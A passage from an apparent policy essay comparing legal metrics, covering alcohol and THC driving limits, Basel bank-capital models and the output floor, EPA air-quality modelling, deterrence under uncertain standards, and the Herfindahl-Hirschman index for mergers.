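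Accuracy about the amount of harm can be worth less. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that precise awards lead people to take precautions in proportion to the harm they are likely to cause, and encourage those who don't know the risks to find out. But precision can't influence people who had no way of knowing how much harm they might do. Kaplow's later article gives the example of a court calculating exactly how much a road accident will reduce the victim's future earnings. No driver could have predicted that figure, so calculating it does nothing to prevent accidents. It may still be useful as compensation, since people who dislike risk would pay something to know that an award will cover their actual losses.

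By this argument, a lighting simulation is more useful than a detailed forecast of a victim's earnings, because a developer can run it on the drawings and lower the building before anyone loses light. The simulation is less useful if the developer can't know which settings the court will prefer.

Disputes over amounts also encourage the overspending on evidence that Kaplow warned about. If £20,000 of extra modelling is likely to raise an award by £50,000, the owner will pay for it, and the developer will pay for modelling to bring the award back down. Together they lose whatever they spend on modelling, because the £50,000 only moves from one to the other. Kaplow suggests that a court could sometimes do better by committing in advance to ignore certain true information. A fixed metric can do this by making the extra modelling irrelevant to the result.

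Diver's broader list of what a rulemaker should compare covers how many people comply, how many cases the rule sorts wrongly, and what the rule costs to write and to apply. He expects sorting errors to matter most when each one does great harm, as a wrongful execution does, and the cost of applying the rule to matter most when officials decide a great many cases. Among four US agencies whose penalties he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. He also notes that police officers are hard to supervise, which is another reason to give them clear rules.

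Driving limits fit both descriptions. A missed drunk driver may kill someone and a wrongful conviction can ruin a career, but the police also need a test that thousands of officers can use.

### Why alcohol limits work fairly well

In most of the United States, the legal alcohol limit for drivers is 0.08 grams per 210 litres of breath or per 100 millilitres of blood. It is a per se limit, so a prosecutor has to prove only that the driver was over it, not that the driver was impaired. The reading is a proxy for dangerous driving, and the case for using it depends on evidence that risk rises with the reading.

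Researchers in Grand Rapids, Michigan, first established that relationship firmly in 1964. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) describes a larger test in Virginia Beach, commissioned by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For 20 months, research teams went to crashes at all hours and asked the drivers for breath, saliva and blood samples. One week after each crash, they returned to the site at the same time of day and stopped two drivers heading in the same direction. Comparing the two groups shows whether a substance is more common among drivers who crash than among other drivers at the same place and time.

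About 2.8% of the 3,353 crash drivers who gave breath samples were above 0.08, against 0.4% of the 6,868 others. After adjusting for age and sex, Compton and Berning estimated the following crash risks relative to a driver with no alcohol.

| Breath alcohol | Relative crash risk |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 2.07 |
| 0.08 | 3.93 |
| 0.10 | 5.64 |
| 0.15 | 12.18 |
| 0.20 and above | 23.29 |

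The study is limited to one city, and two-thirds of its crashes damaged only property. The teams also excluded drivers who were too impaired to give informed consent, so the most dangerous drivers are probably missing. Still, the results broadly agreed with earlier studies, and a legislator can learn a good deal from a curve this steep about what a higher or lower limit would do.

Crash risk rises smoothly with blood alcohol, with no jump at 0.08 to determine where the limit should be. A driver at 0.07 is already about three times as likely to crash as a sober one. A legislature that wanted to act once the risk had doubled would choose 0.05, but that figure depends on the statistical model. In an earlier model, the risk at 0.10 was only 2.66 times the sober level, less than half of Compton and Berning's estimate, and there was no extra risk at 0.04. Under that model the risk would double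 somewhere above 0.05. Compton and Berning say that their own model fits the new data better, but the difference between the models shows that even a very exact breath reading can leave a driver's crash risk quite uncertain.

Recent evidence suggests that the 0.08 limit is also calibrated for people who have taken only alcohol. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Research Shows Risks of Combining Cannabis Edibles and Alcohol* (2026) reports a trial in which volunteers ate a brownie, with or without cannabis, and then had a drink, with or without alcohol. Thirty people enrolled and 25 completed all seven sessions, which included drives in a simulator. The combination impaired their driving more, and for longer, than either drug alone. The researchers concluded that 0.08 is probably too lenient for someone who has taken both.

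The Virginia Beach study seems to contradict this, but the Johns Hopkins trial is better evidence about recently taken cannabis and alcohol, because its researchers gave people a known dose shortly before they drove. In the Virginia Beach study, drivers at 0.05 or above had 6.75 times the crash risk of sober drivers if they had taken no other drug and 5.34 times if they had, a difference that could be due to chance. That comparison combined all drugs, including prescription medicines, and a drug test can detect some drugs long after their effects have ended. The Johns Hopkins trial has its own limits, since it had only a few participants and no real crashes.

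### Why THC limits work badly

*The Uneasy Case for Marijuana as Chemical Impairment* (Roth, 2015) explains that several US states copied the alcohol model when they legalised cannabis. They set limits for delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, usually at 2 or 5 nanograms per millilitre of blood (ng/mL). *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes* (Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues, 2025) counts six states with such limits and twelve more with zero-tolerance laws, which prohibit driving with any detectable THC. Canada has thresholds at 2 and 5 ng/mL, and prosecutors can choose to bring the more serious form of the charge at the higher one.

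The laboratory test for THC is good. The method that Fitzgerald and colleagues used can measure amounts down to 0.5 ng/mL, and at that level it is accurate to within about 20%. But detecting THC doesn't establish that a person is impaired, because the effects of smoking cannabis usually last three to five hours, while traces of THC can remain in the blood for up to 30 days. The body clears alcohol within a day or two.

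Fitzgerald and colleagues asked 190 regular cannabis users to abstain for at least 48 hours, then took blood samples and tested them in a driving simulator for 25 minutes. The median reported time since last use was three days. Even so, 43% had at least 0.5 ng/mL of THC in their blood and would have broken a zero-tolerance law. Of all participants, 24% had at least 2 ng/mL and 5.3% had at least 5 ng/mL. Participants at or above each cut-off did not drive significantly worse than those below it.

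One woman had 16.2 ng/mL before smoking anything that day, more than three times the highest common limit, and drove slightly better than average. Her level reached 135 ng/mL 14 minutes after she began smoking a cannabis cigarette and had fallen to 16.5 about five hours later. That it fell almost exactly to where it started suggests that 16.2 was her normal level and that she had not secretly smoked that morning.

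These findings call for caution because the researchers relied on a saliva test and the participants' own word to confirm that they had abstained. Only ten people were at or above 5 ng/mL, so a moderate difference in their driving could have gone unnoticed. The study also had no comparison group of non-users, so all the participants may have driven a little badly. *Driving by frequent cannabis users ‘the morning after’* partly addresses this last problem by comparing 65 frequent users, 12 to 15 hours after their last smoke, with 65 non-users of the same age and sex. The users weaved slightly less than the non-users, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

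The limits also miss impaired drivers. *The failings of per se limits to detect cannabis-induced driving impairment* (Arkell, Spindle and colleagues, 2021) checked several existing limits against data from a simulator trial. According to NORML's *Driving Simulator Study* (2021), a summary by a group that campaigns for legal cannabis, nearly half the participants showed no impairment 30 minutes after inhaling cannabis, although they were over common limits. Several others were impaired three and a half hours after inhaling it, when they were under the limits.

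Edible cannabis produces more of these misses, because it impairs people while raising the THC in their blood only slightly. *How Do Cannabis Edibles Affect Driving?* (Kuntz, 2026) describes a Toronto trial in which Le Foll and colleagues gave 40 people gummies containing 0, 2, 10 or 20 mg of THC without telling them the dose. The participants drove a simulator two and five hours later, and the main measure was how far the car weaved within its lane. Weaving increased by 3.3 cm after 20 mg and by 2.0 cm after 10 mg. Earlier research had equated an increase of 2.4 cm with a blood alcohol level of 0.05, so the larger dose was above that mark and the smaller one somewhat below it. Yet THC in the blood peaked at only 3.4 ng/mL after the larger dose and 1.6 ng/mL after the smaller.

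Together these results show why no cut-off works well.

| THC cut-off | Regular users at or above it after about 48 hours or more without cannabis | Peak after a 10 mg edible (1.6 ng/mL) | Peak after a 20 mg edible (3.4 ng/mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 ng/mL** | 43% | Over | Over |
| **2 ng/mL** | 24% | Under | Over |
| **5 ng/mL** | 5.3% | Under | Under |

A limit of 5 ng/mL clears most people who have abstained, but it misses people who drive after a large edible. Lowering the limit to 2 ng/mL catches those drivers when their blood level peaks, but also catches about a quarter of regular users who have abstained. In the earlier example of the 100 plants, a stricter cut-off added some false alarms but reduced misses, which could be worthwhile. Here, the same reading can come from someone who is impaired now or someone who last smoked days ago, so moving the cut-off helps very little. A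 pharmacological simulation that used the blood sample to calculate the exact level at the time of driving would not help much either, because it would narrow only the measurement gap.

Some evidence favours THC limits. *Potency-Related Effects of Smoked Cannabis on Simulated Driving Performance*, a randomised trial by Brands, Zaweel and colleagues using cannabis of different strengths, found that people with more THC in their blood weaved more and reacted more slowly. This is good evidence that THC concentration gives some information about impairment. But the correlation may still be too weak to separate safe drivers from dangerous ones, especially when the police don't know whether, when or how a driver took cannabis.

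Evidence from real crashes is mixed. The National Safety Council's *Position on Cannabis and Driving* cites a 2004 study by Drummer and colleagues, which found that the odds of being responsible for a crash were 2.7 times as high for drivers with any THC in their blood as for drug-free drivers. At 5 ng/mL or more, the odds were 6.6 times as high, similar to the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.15. This result would support the 5 ng/mL limit if later studies had repeated it, but Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brubacher and colleagues that found no statistically significant increase in risk even above 5 ng/mL.

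In Virginia Beach, drivers who tested positive for THC were 1.25 times as likely to crash as drivers with no drugs, before adjustment for other factors. Adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity reduced this to 1.05, and also adjusting for alcohol reduced it to 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.22. Young men, for example, may both crash more often and use more cannabis, which would have produced the original figure. These results don't show that driving while high is safe, because the saliva test counted anyone with detectable THC, and a large group of sober users could have hidden a smaller group of dangerous drivers. A law that uses detectable THC as its metric also fails to distinguish between these groups.

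The simulator trials leave little doubt that cannabis can impair driving. The evidence that a fixed concentration identifies impaired drivers is much weaker, and even the favourable study by Drummer and colleagues concerns average risk among drivers who crashed, not how many safe drivers a limit would catch. Once the laboratory has the blood, a THC limit is about as simple to apply as an alcohol limit. The difference is that alcohol readings are linked to crash risk strongly enough for a legislature to argue sensibly about 0.05 or 0.08. With THC, choosing between limits of 2 and 5 mostly determines which people the law treats wrongly.

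California chose not to set a THC limit. Berkeley Law (2017) explains that under the state's legalisation measure, prosecutors could prove driving under the influence of cannabis only by showing impairment. Whether the driver was impaired is the right legal question, but courts need a reliable way to answer it. In the Johns Hopkins trial, standard field sobriety tests, in which drivers perform simple physical tasks, identified people as intoxicated only when they had drunk enough to reach 0.08, and did not detect the effects of cannabis. Criminal Legal News' *The Flawed Science of Cannabis Impairment Detection* describes a paper by William McNichol that criticises both THC thresholds and the police officers who testify as experts in recognising drugged drivers.

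Fitzgerald and colleagues are less pessimistic about the officers. In their earlier work, people who drove worse in the simulator also showed more signs of impairment on field sobriety tests given by trained officers. They think the best current protocol combines roadside observations with a laboratory test, but admit that it is not good enough. Under that approach, a THC reading would still help show that a driver had used cannabis, but a court would need other evidence that the driver was impaired.

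## Consistency: whether different assessors reach the same result

Two good laboratories will report almost the same amount of THC in a blood sample. But a regular user can be over the legal limit while sober, so the test is a poor measure of impairment even though its results are consistent.

Assessors can also be right on average while disagreeing with each other. Suppose 2% of a bank's borrowers will default next year, and five honest analysts predict 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. Their average is right, but the bank's legal position depends on which analyst it employs. If another five analysts all predict 1%, they are consistent but wrong. Comparing their reports can't reveal this shared error, so somebody has to wait and count the defaults to find it.

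If assessors can choose a simulation's inputs, honest ones will get different answers, because the evidence usually supports several choices. Even with Waldram's simple method, the surveyors in *Cooper* disagreed about which parts of a bedroom floor to count. A simulation involves many more such choices, and its output may also need interpreting, which was the judge's worry about the coloured plans. If the person choosing gains from a particular answer, the errors will tend to favour that answer.

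Bank capital provides unusually good evidence on both problems, because supervisors have repeatedly asked dozens of banks to assess the same assets.

### How a bank's estimates set its capital

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its owners, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees international standards for how much capital banks need, and each country writes them into its own law. Under the main requirement, a bank multiplies each loan by a percentage called a risk weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must have capital of at least 8% of that total. A £100 loan with a risk weight of 100% requires £8 of capital, and one with a risk weight of 20% requires £1.60.

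Under the standardised approach, banks look up the weights in a table. In the Basel Committee's *CRE20 Standardised approach*, the weight is generally 100% for a loan to a company without a credit rating, and can be 30% for an ordinary mortgage for 70% of a home's value. The approach takes little account of anything else about the borrower.

Supervisors may instead allow a bank to use internal models. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD) and the share of the loan it would then lose (LGD, for "loss given default"). The Committee's formula converts these estimates into a capital requirement. For a loan to a company, it is

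capital = LGD × (stressed default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment

The stressed default rate is the share of similar loans that would default in a year so bad that it should happen only once in a thousand. The formula calculates this rate from the PD, then subtracts the PD because banks should already have set money aside for ordinary losses. The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans. If the PD is 1%, the stressed default rate is about 14%. With an LGD of 45% and two and a half years left to run, the loan needs capital of 45% × 13% × 1.26, or about £7.40 per £100.

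Two honest banks could easily disagree about this loan. Suppose the first uses ten years of records. In each of eight normal years, 0.5% of similar borrowers defaulted, and in each of two bad years, 3% did, so the average is 1%. The second bank uses only the last five years, all of them normal, and gets 0.5%. It has also recovered more from past defaults, so it estimates an LGD of 30%. Under the same formula, the second bank needs only about £3.70 of capital for the loan, half of what the first bank needs.

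The leverage ratio avoids these estimates by dividing a bank's highest-quality capital by its total exposures, without risk weights. The Basel minimum is 3%. Banks can still value the same asset differently, but their estimates of a borrower's chance of default don't affect the ratio.

### Banks that rated the same borrowers

Average risk weights can differ between banks even if their models are consistent, because one bank may have safer customers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) estimated that real differences in risk explained up to three quarters of the variation in weights for loans. To study the rest, the Committee asked 32 large banks for their PD and LGD estimates for 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it had lent to, so these were the figures it used in practice.

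The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default (LGD) spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Governments and large companies seldom default, so banks have few losses to base their estimates on. Many banks had assigned a single LGD to most of these borrowers, and that figure differed from bank to bank.

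The Committee next started every bank at a hypothetical capital ratio of 10% and replaced its risk weights with the group's median. One bank's ratio fell by 2.2 percentage points and another's rose by 1.8, but 22 of the 32 banks stayed within 1 point of 10%. This calculation assumed that the banks' weights for everything else, including household lending, were average. If a bank's deviations extended to all its lending, the effect would be considerably larger, but the Committee considered that estimate less reliable, partly because banks have better data on household loans.

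These results suggest a compromise between free models and fixed tables. A regulator could remove much of the disagreement by fixing only LGD, the input for which banks have the least evidence. When the Committee replaced every bank's LGD with the median but left the PDs alone, the spread in risk weights fell by about 70% for governments, 45% for banks and a third for companies. Replacing only the PDs reduced the spread less. In its 2017 reforms, the Committee stopped banks from using their own LGD estimates for loans to banks and large companies. Similarly, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) reports that variation in PDs has fallen in recent years, while variation in LGDs shows no clear trend.

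The Committee found broadly similar disagreement about trading portfolios. For its second *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report of 2013, the Committee had 17 banks model the same imaginary trades. For the largest portfolio, the implied capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Supervisors multiply the models' results by a factor that differs between banks, but the range did not change when the Committee applied the same factor to every bank.

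Much of this requirement comes from value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that the portfolio's actual losses should exceed only 1% of the time. The Committee recalculated VaR using the same length of data, method of scaling up daily losses and method of picking out the worst 1%, but this removed only about a third of the variation. The rest came from the banks' own calculations of daily profits and losses, which differed even though the trades were identical. Standardizing a few visible settings may therefore achieve little if each assessor still builds the underlying data.

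The EBA runs a similar exercise every year. It measures dispersion by dividing the difference between the first and third quartiles of the results by their sum. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers the internal models of 43 banks, and a companion volume with the same title (EBA, 2026) covers the standardised approach. The last column below converts each average into the ratio between the two quartiles.

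| Method | Average dispersion | Upper result divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| **Standardised approach (main component)** | 8% | 1.2 |
| **VaR** | 14% | 1.3 |
| **Stressed VaR, which uses data from a past crisis** | 27% | 1.7 |
| **Incremental risk charge, for defaults and downgrades** | 43% | 2.5 |

The fixed method is the most consistent, and the models become less consistent as they depend more on rare events. Banks choose their own crisis period for stressed VaR, and their figures were closer together when the EBA compared only banks that had chosen the same period.

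But the standardised approach doesn't produce perfect agreement either. Some banks put the same instrument in different categories, and many interpreted one of the exercise's reporting instructions differently. About a quarter of the banks took part in a separate check of the formula that combines the parts of the calculation. They got the same result for most portfolios, but a few banks still got a different answer. The EBA concludes that supervisors need to check how banks classify their assets, because a doubtful classification can change the requirement substantially even when the arithmetic is right.

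Both methods have also become more consistent as assessors have gained practice. Dispersion in the standardised approach fell from 16% in 2022 to 8% in 2025, and dispersion in VaR fell from 27% in 2021 to 14%. A legislator who compares a mature metric with a new simulation may therefore overestimate how much of the disagreement is permanent.

The Basel Committee warned that if all banks modelled risk in the same way, the financial system could become less stable. For example, if every bank's model showed a sudden rise in the risk of the same bond, the banks might all try to sell it at once, and its price would collapse.

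### When the assessor gains from the result

A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so it has an incentive to make low estimates. Exercises with shared portfolios can't detect a bias that all the banks share, because they compare each bank with the median, which would also be too low. To detect it, researchers have to compare the estimates with actual defaults.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual German loans to compare those whose capital requirements depended on the bank's own estimates with those that still had standard weights. The comparison was possible because Germany allowed banks to start using internal models for capital requirements in 2007, and banks moved their loans to the new system in stages.

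An earlier version of the paper by Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that the estimates banks used for regulation were systematically 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights but higher rates of default and loss. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 1% when the true figure is 2%. With the LGD and maturity of the original example, the Committee's formula would require about £9.20 of capital per £100 at the true PD, but the bank has only £7.40, about a fifth less.

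Honest mistakes could explain some of this. Many of these loans came due during or soon after the financial crisis, when any estimate based on earlier, calmer years would have been too low. But such mistakes don't easily explain why *The limits of model-based regulation* found more underreporting at banks that gained more from it. The paper also found that banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than the official estimates implied.

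The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016) made a larger international comparison of estimates with outcomes, covering loans to households and small businesses at 35 banks. The average results seem more reassuring, because the estimates were only slightly too cautious, with 0.87 to 0.97 actual defaults for each one predicted, depending on the type of loan. But the ratio was below 0.5 at some banks and above 1.5 at others. Part of that variation reflects local recessions, and few banks supplied more than five years of data.

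The studies are compatible because they cover different loans and the Committee's average could hide a bias at the banks that gained the most. The German study is the better evidence about incentives because it has a comparison group. It gives regulators a good reason not to accept an estimate merely because the bank's method looks sophisticated, though it doesn't show that internal models underestimate risk everywhere.

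Behn, Haselmann and Vig drew a stronger conclusion in a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argued that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than adding to the existing ones. Their later review of the research (2025) also favours simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, combined with high capital requirements.

### Simple rules and what they reward

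Haldane and Madouros, both of the Bank of England, made the best-known case for simplicity in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). A dog catches a frisbee by running so that the frisbee stays at a roughly constant angle in its view, without predicting the path from speed, spin, wind and gravity as a physicist might. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators of a complicated financial system should also prefer rules that need very little information.

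Part of their argument is that a model with many estimated quantities needs a long history of data. With only a short one, it will fit accidents of the past and predict the future badly. This is a realistic worry for banks, since the Basel Committee's 2013 survey found that only a quarter of loan portfolios had more than ten years of internal data behind their PDs. The other part is that a large bank's capital calculation can involve millions of separate steps, which no outsider can realistically check, so the bank has plenty of room to choose favourable methods.

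They also compared about 100 large banks on the eve of the financial crisis. The leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing banks that later failed from those that survived. But this test covers a single crisis, in which assets with low risk weights, such as highly rated mortgage securities, caused many of the losses. Most of the banks also faced no leverage limit at the time, so they had little reason to manage that ratio.

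Critics of the leverage ratio reply that it rewards risky lending. A bank that needs the same capital for every loan will prefer the loans that earn the most, which are usually the riskier ones. The invented loans below each have a face value of £100.

| | Safe loan | Risky loan |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly profit after expected losses** | £0.90 | £1.50 |
| **Capital needed at a 3% leverage ratio** | £3 | £3 |
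| **Profit as a share of that capital** | 30% | 50% |
| **Capital needed with risk weights of 20% and 100%** | £1.60 | £8 |
| **Profit as a share of that capital** | 56% | 19% |

The bank earns more on its capital from the risky loan if only the leverage ratio applies, but more from the safe one if risk weights apply. The standardised approach has the same problem as the leverage ratio on a smaller scale, because a bank can look for the riskiest borrowers within each category. In *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, an opinion article for American Banker, Wiener (2026) expects revised US capital rules to improve the returns on mortgages enough to bring banks back into the market. If Wiener is right, changing the weights can change whom banks lend to.

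The reply is a convincing objection to relying on the leverage ratio alone. The 2013 exercise showed that banks can rank borrowers by risk quite consistently, and an unweighted measure doesn't use that information. But a bank can face both a risk-weighted requirement and a leverage ratio. The first discourages it from taking on too many risky loans, and the second limits how far it can grow by describing its assets as safe. The Basel standards have combined the two since the crisis.

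### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee added the output floor, another way to combine a fixed measure with a model. A bank that uses internal models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with standardised methods, and the total it uses for its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5% of the standardised total.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets come to 100 under the standardised approach and 50 under its own models. The floor is 72.5, so the bank has to use that figure instead of 50. At 8%, its capital requirement rises from 4.0 to 5.8. The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan, so low estimates in one part of the business can offset high ones elsewhere.

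The floor also makes different banks' results more alike. If three banks with identical assets had models that produced totals of 50, 60 and 90, their requirements would be 4.0, 4.8 and 7.2 without the floor, and 5.8, 5.8 and 7.2 with it. The first two banks would then have the same requirement, and neither could reduce it by lowering its estimates further. The third bank's requirement would still differ because the floor doesn't change high results.

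The floor works only because the standardised total doesn't depend on the bank's own estimates. The second of the Committee's 2013 reports examined an older floor for a complicated type of trading portfolio. Banks calculated that floor from their own estimates of probability of default and loss given default, and it varied between banks even more than the model results it was supposed to limit.

However, the output floor brings back some of the problems of crude weights. Once a bank's modelled requirement falls below the floor, an additional loan raises its requirement according to the standardised weight, whatever the bank knows about the borrower. A loan to a safe company without a credit rating then requires as much capital as a loan to a risky unrated one. The number of banks affected will depend on how far their modelled requirements fall below the standardised ones. In the 2013 exercise,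 modelled weights for loans to banks and companies were lower on average than standardised weights at all but two of the participating banks, although modelled weights for governments tended to be higher.

Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. The EU introduced it at 50% in January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and is set by law to rise in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with temporary concessions for some loans. The EU has been slower to replace its models for trading risk. According to a regulatory digest on Mondaq, the EBA said in August 2025 that banks would keep applying the older model rules in its benchmarking exercises. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority announced in 2025 that its version of the reforms, including the floor, would start on 1 January 2027.

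The United States had still not settled its version in July 2026. *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that three federal regulators issued new proposals in March 2026 and rescinded a controversial set from 2023. Large US banks already face a stricter limit in one respect, because a 2010 law prevents them from using models to reduce their minimum capital below what the generally applicable standard weights require.

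### A simulation fixed by law

Air pollution law in the United States shows that a legislature can demand consistency and still use a simulation. A new chemical plant above the Clean Air Act's 100-ton cut-off may need a permit under a programme for areas where the air is clean enough. To get one, its owner must show that the plant won't push pollution above the permitted levels. The tonnage determines who has to apply, and a plume model helps determine whether the plant may go ahead.

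According to a summary of *40 CFR Appendix W to Part 51*, Congress required consistency in air quality modelling in 1977, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published its Guideline on Air Quality Models the next year. The agency also made the Guideline part of its regulations. The latest revision, *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024), quotes the EPA's duty under the Clean Air Act to specify the models "with reasonable particularity". In an earlier revision, the EPA (1996) said the Guideline was meant to promote consistency and give users a common basis for estimating pollution.

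The Guideline names preferred models for particular situations. AERMOD is the usual one for pollution that travels up to 50 kilometres from a plant. The user enters the height of the chimney, the temperature and speed of the gases, the shape of the land and nearby buildings, and hourly weather data. The program then calculates the pollutant's concentration at each point on a grid around the plant for every hour, which is nearly 44,000 hours for five years of weather. The applicant adds the pollution already in the air and compares the total with the legal limit.

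The EPA prescribes many of the inputs as well as the program, because naming a program would achieve little if applicants could choose everything they put into it. For a new plant, the emission rate is normally the highest that the permit would allow, even if the owner expects to emit less. The weather data should cover five years from a representative weather station, or at least one year from the site itself. If neither is practical, the applicant can use at least three years of output from a weather model. The law also gives no credit for building a chimney taller than good engineering practice requires, so an owner can't pass by spreading the same pollution more widely.

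Two consultants may still disagree about which weather station is representative, or whether the land around a plant counts as urban. The EPA recommends that the applicant agree a written modelling protocol with the permit authority beforehand, which settles many of these questions before either side knows the result. The applicant runs the model and wants a low figure, just as a bank does. But the EPA publishes the program free of charge, so an official with the applicant's input files can rerun it and should get the same concentrations. Outsiders can't easily do this with a bank's internal model.

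An applicant who thinks a preferred model is unsuitable can ask to use another and justify it in one of three ways. The applicant can show that the alternative gives practically the same results, which the EPA defines as within 2% of the preferred model's, or use air pollution measurements to show that it performs better for the case. If no preferred model suits the case, the applicant must show, among other things, that independent scientists have reviewed the alternative and that it isn't biased towards low estimates. An EPA regional office decides, with the agreement of the Model Clearinghouse, a central group that keeps the regions from developing different practices.

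This procedure allows for accuracy without letting each side choose its own model. In *Cooper*, a surveyor proposed a different way of assessing the light in a room after the building had gone up and the owners had sued. A plant's owner, by contrast, has to defend an alternative model before the permit decision, against measured data and criteria that the EPA did not write for that particular plant.

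The EPA considers errors of 10% to 40% typical when its preferred models predict the highest concentration that will occur somewhere in an area at some time. Predictions for a particular place and hour are much less reliable. Many limits apply to high concentrations wherever they occur, so the law mostly relies on predictions that the models can make reasonably well. Even so, an error of 40% could easily determine whether a plant passes. Two identical plants in the same place will get the same result, but that result may be wrong.

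The EPA also says that it does not promote consistency at the expense of accurate models and data. This is hard to achieve over short periods because updating a model that is part of a regulation takes time. The EPA's *Revision to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2005) replaced an older model, ISC3, with AERMOD. The agency had proposed the change in 2000, so most applicants spent five years using a model that it already wanted to replace. The EPA revised the Guideline again in 2017 and 2024.

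Air pollution is probably easier to simulate with a fixed model than bank risk. Smoke obeys the same physical laws in Ohio and Texas, and researchers can test a plume model by releasing a harmless gas and measuring where it goes. Defaults depend on local laws, customers and economic conditions, and the most important defaults happen too rarely to provide frequent tests of a model. If every bank had to use the same model, its mistakes could also lead them all to sell the same assets, which is the danger the Basel Committee described. Power plants don't react to each other's modelling results in that way, but an error in AERMOD still affects permits across the country until the EPA corrects it.

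## Predictability: whether people can know the result in advance

A plant owner who agrees a modelling protocol with the permit authority can learn before construction whether the plant will pass. Most drivers leaving a pub have to guess whether they are over the alcohol limit, because they don't own a breath-testing machine. The result of a police breath test is therefore unpredictable for them, even though the test is consistent, in that two officers with working machines will get nearly the same reading.

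Results can also be predictable to each party without being consistent between parties. A bank knows how much capital its own model requires for a loan, even if another bank's model would require twice as much.

To predict a result, a party needs the method, the inputs and some assurance that the decision-maker will use the same ones later. The developer in *Cooper* could calculate the Waldram figures from the drawings, but it couldn't be sure which light the court would count.

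### What people gain from knowing

Predictability is most useful before decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as building an office block or merging two companies. Freshfields' *The CMA's Revised Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers, has made predictability one of its four aims, along with pace, proportionality and process.

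Predictability also helps people settle disputes without a trial. Suppose a neighbour sues for £500,000 over lost light, and a trial would cost each side £60,000 that it can't recover. If the neighbour thinks they have a 70% chance of winning and the developer thinks it is only 30%, the neighbour expects to gain £290,000 from a trial and the developer expects to lose £210,000, so no payment would satisfy both. If a shared method brings their estimates to 60% and 50%, the neighbour will accept anything above £240,000 and the developer will pay up to £310,000, so they can settle. Similar forecasts make this possible even if both are wrong.

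Predictability can also make treatment more equal. When the law is vague, a company that employs former officials can predict the regulator's decisions better than a small competitor can. A published cut-off gives both companies the same information.

### Too much caution and too little

People who can't predict a legal result may become more careful or less careful. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, identified two opposing effects. An uncertain standard weakens the incentive to be careful because someone who breaks it may escape punishment, but it also strengthens that incentive because extra care reduces the chance of punishment.

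In an invented example, the law requires a plant's owner to fit "adequate" filters, which cost £10,000 each. The right number is five. If a court later decides the owner fitted too few, it will fine them £100,000.

| Number the court may require | Filters the owner fits | Owner's expected cost, including fines |
|---|---|---|
| **5, known in advance** | 5 | £50,000 |
| **4, 5 or 6, equally likely** | 6 | £60,000 |
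| **Any number from 0 to 10, equally likely** | 0 | £91,000 |

The court requires five filters on average in every row. In the second row, the sixth filter costs £10,000 but removes a one-in-three chance of the fine, so the owner fits one too many. In the third row, each filter reduces the chance of a fine by only one in eleven, which is worth about £9,100, so the owner buys none. Raising the fine to £120,000 would make each filter worth about £10,900, and the owner would then fit all ten. A regulator that raises penalties to make up for uncertainty can therefore turn too little caution into too much. The jump from no filters to ten would be more gradual if the court's decisions clustered around five.

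The owner's expected cost rises with uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that this can happen even when a company barely changes its behaviour. They use this to explain why large, well-advised companies ask agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) explains that uncertainty harms companies when enforcement is targeted, meaning that enforcement is more likely for larger departures from the law. A company's preference for a clear rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule serves the public, since a clear but badly placed cut-off may suit the company.

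### Counting market shares

Predictability is hard to achieve in merger control because the legal question is about the future. The US Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce it, but if the companies won't abandon a merger, the agencies have to persuade a court to block it.

The usual metric is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000. Five firms with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% have an HHI of 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest merge, their combined share of 25% contributes 625 instead of 325, so the HHI rises by 300 to 2,550. The increase is always twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 15 × 10.

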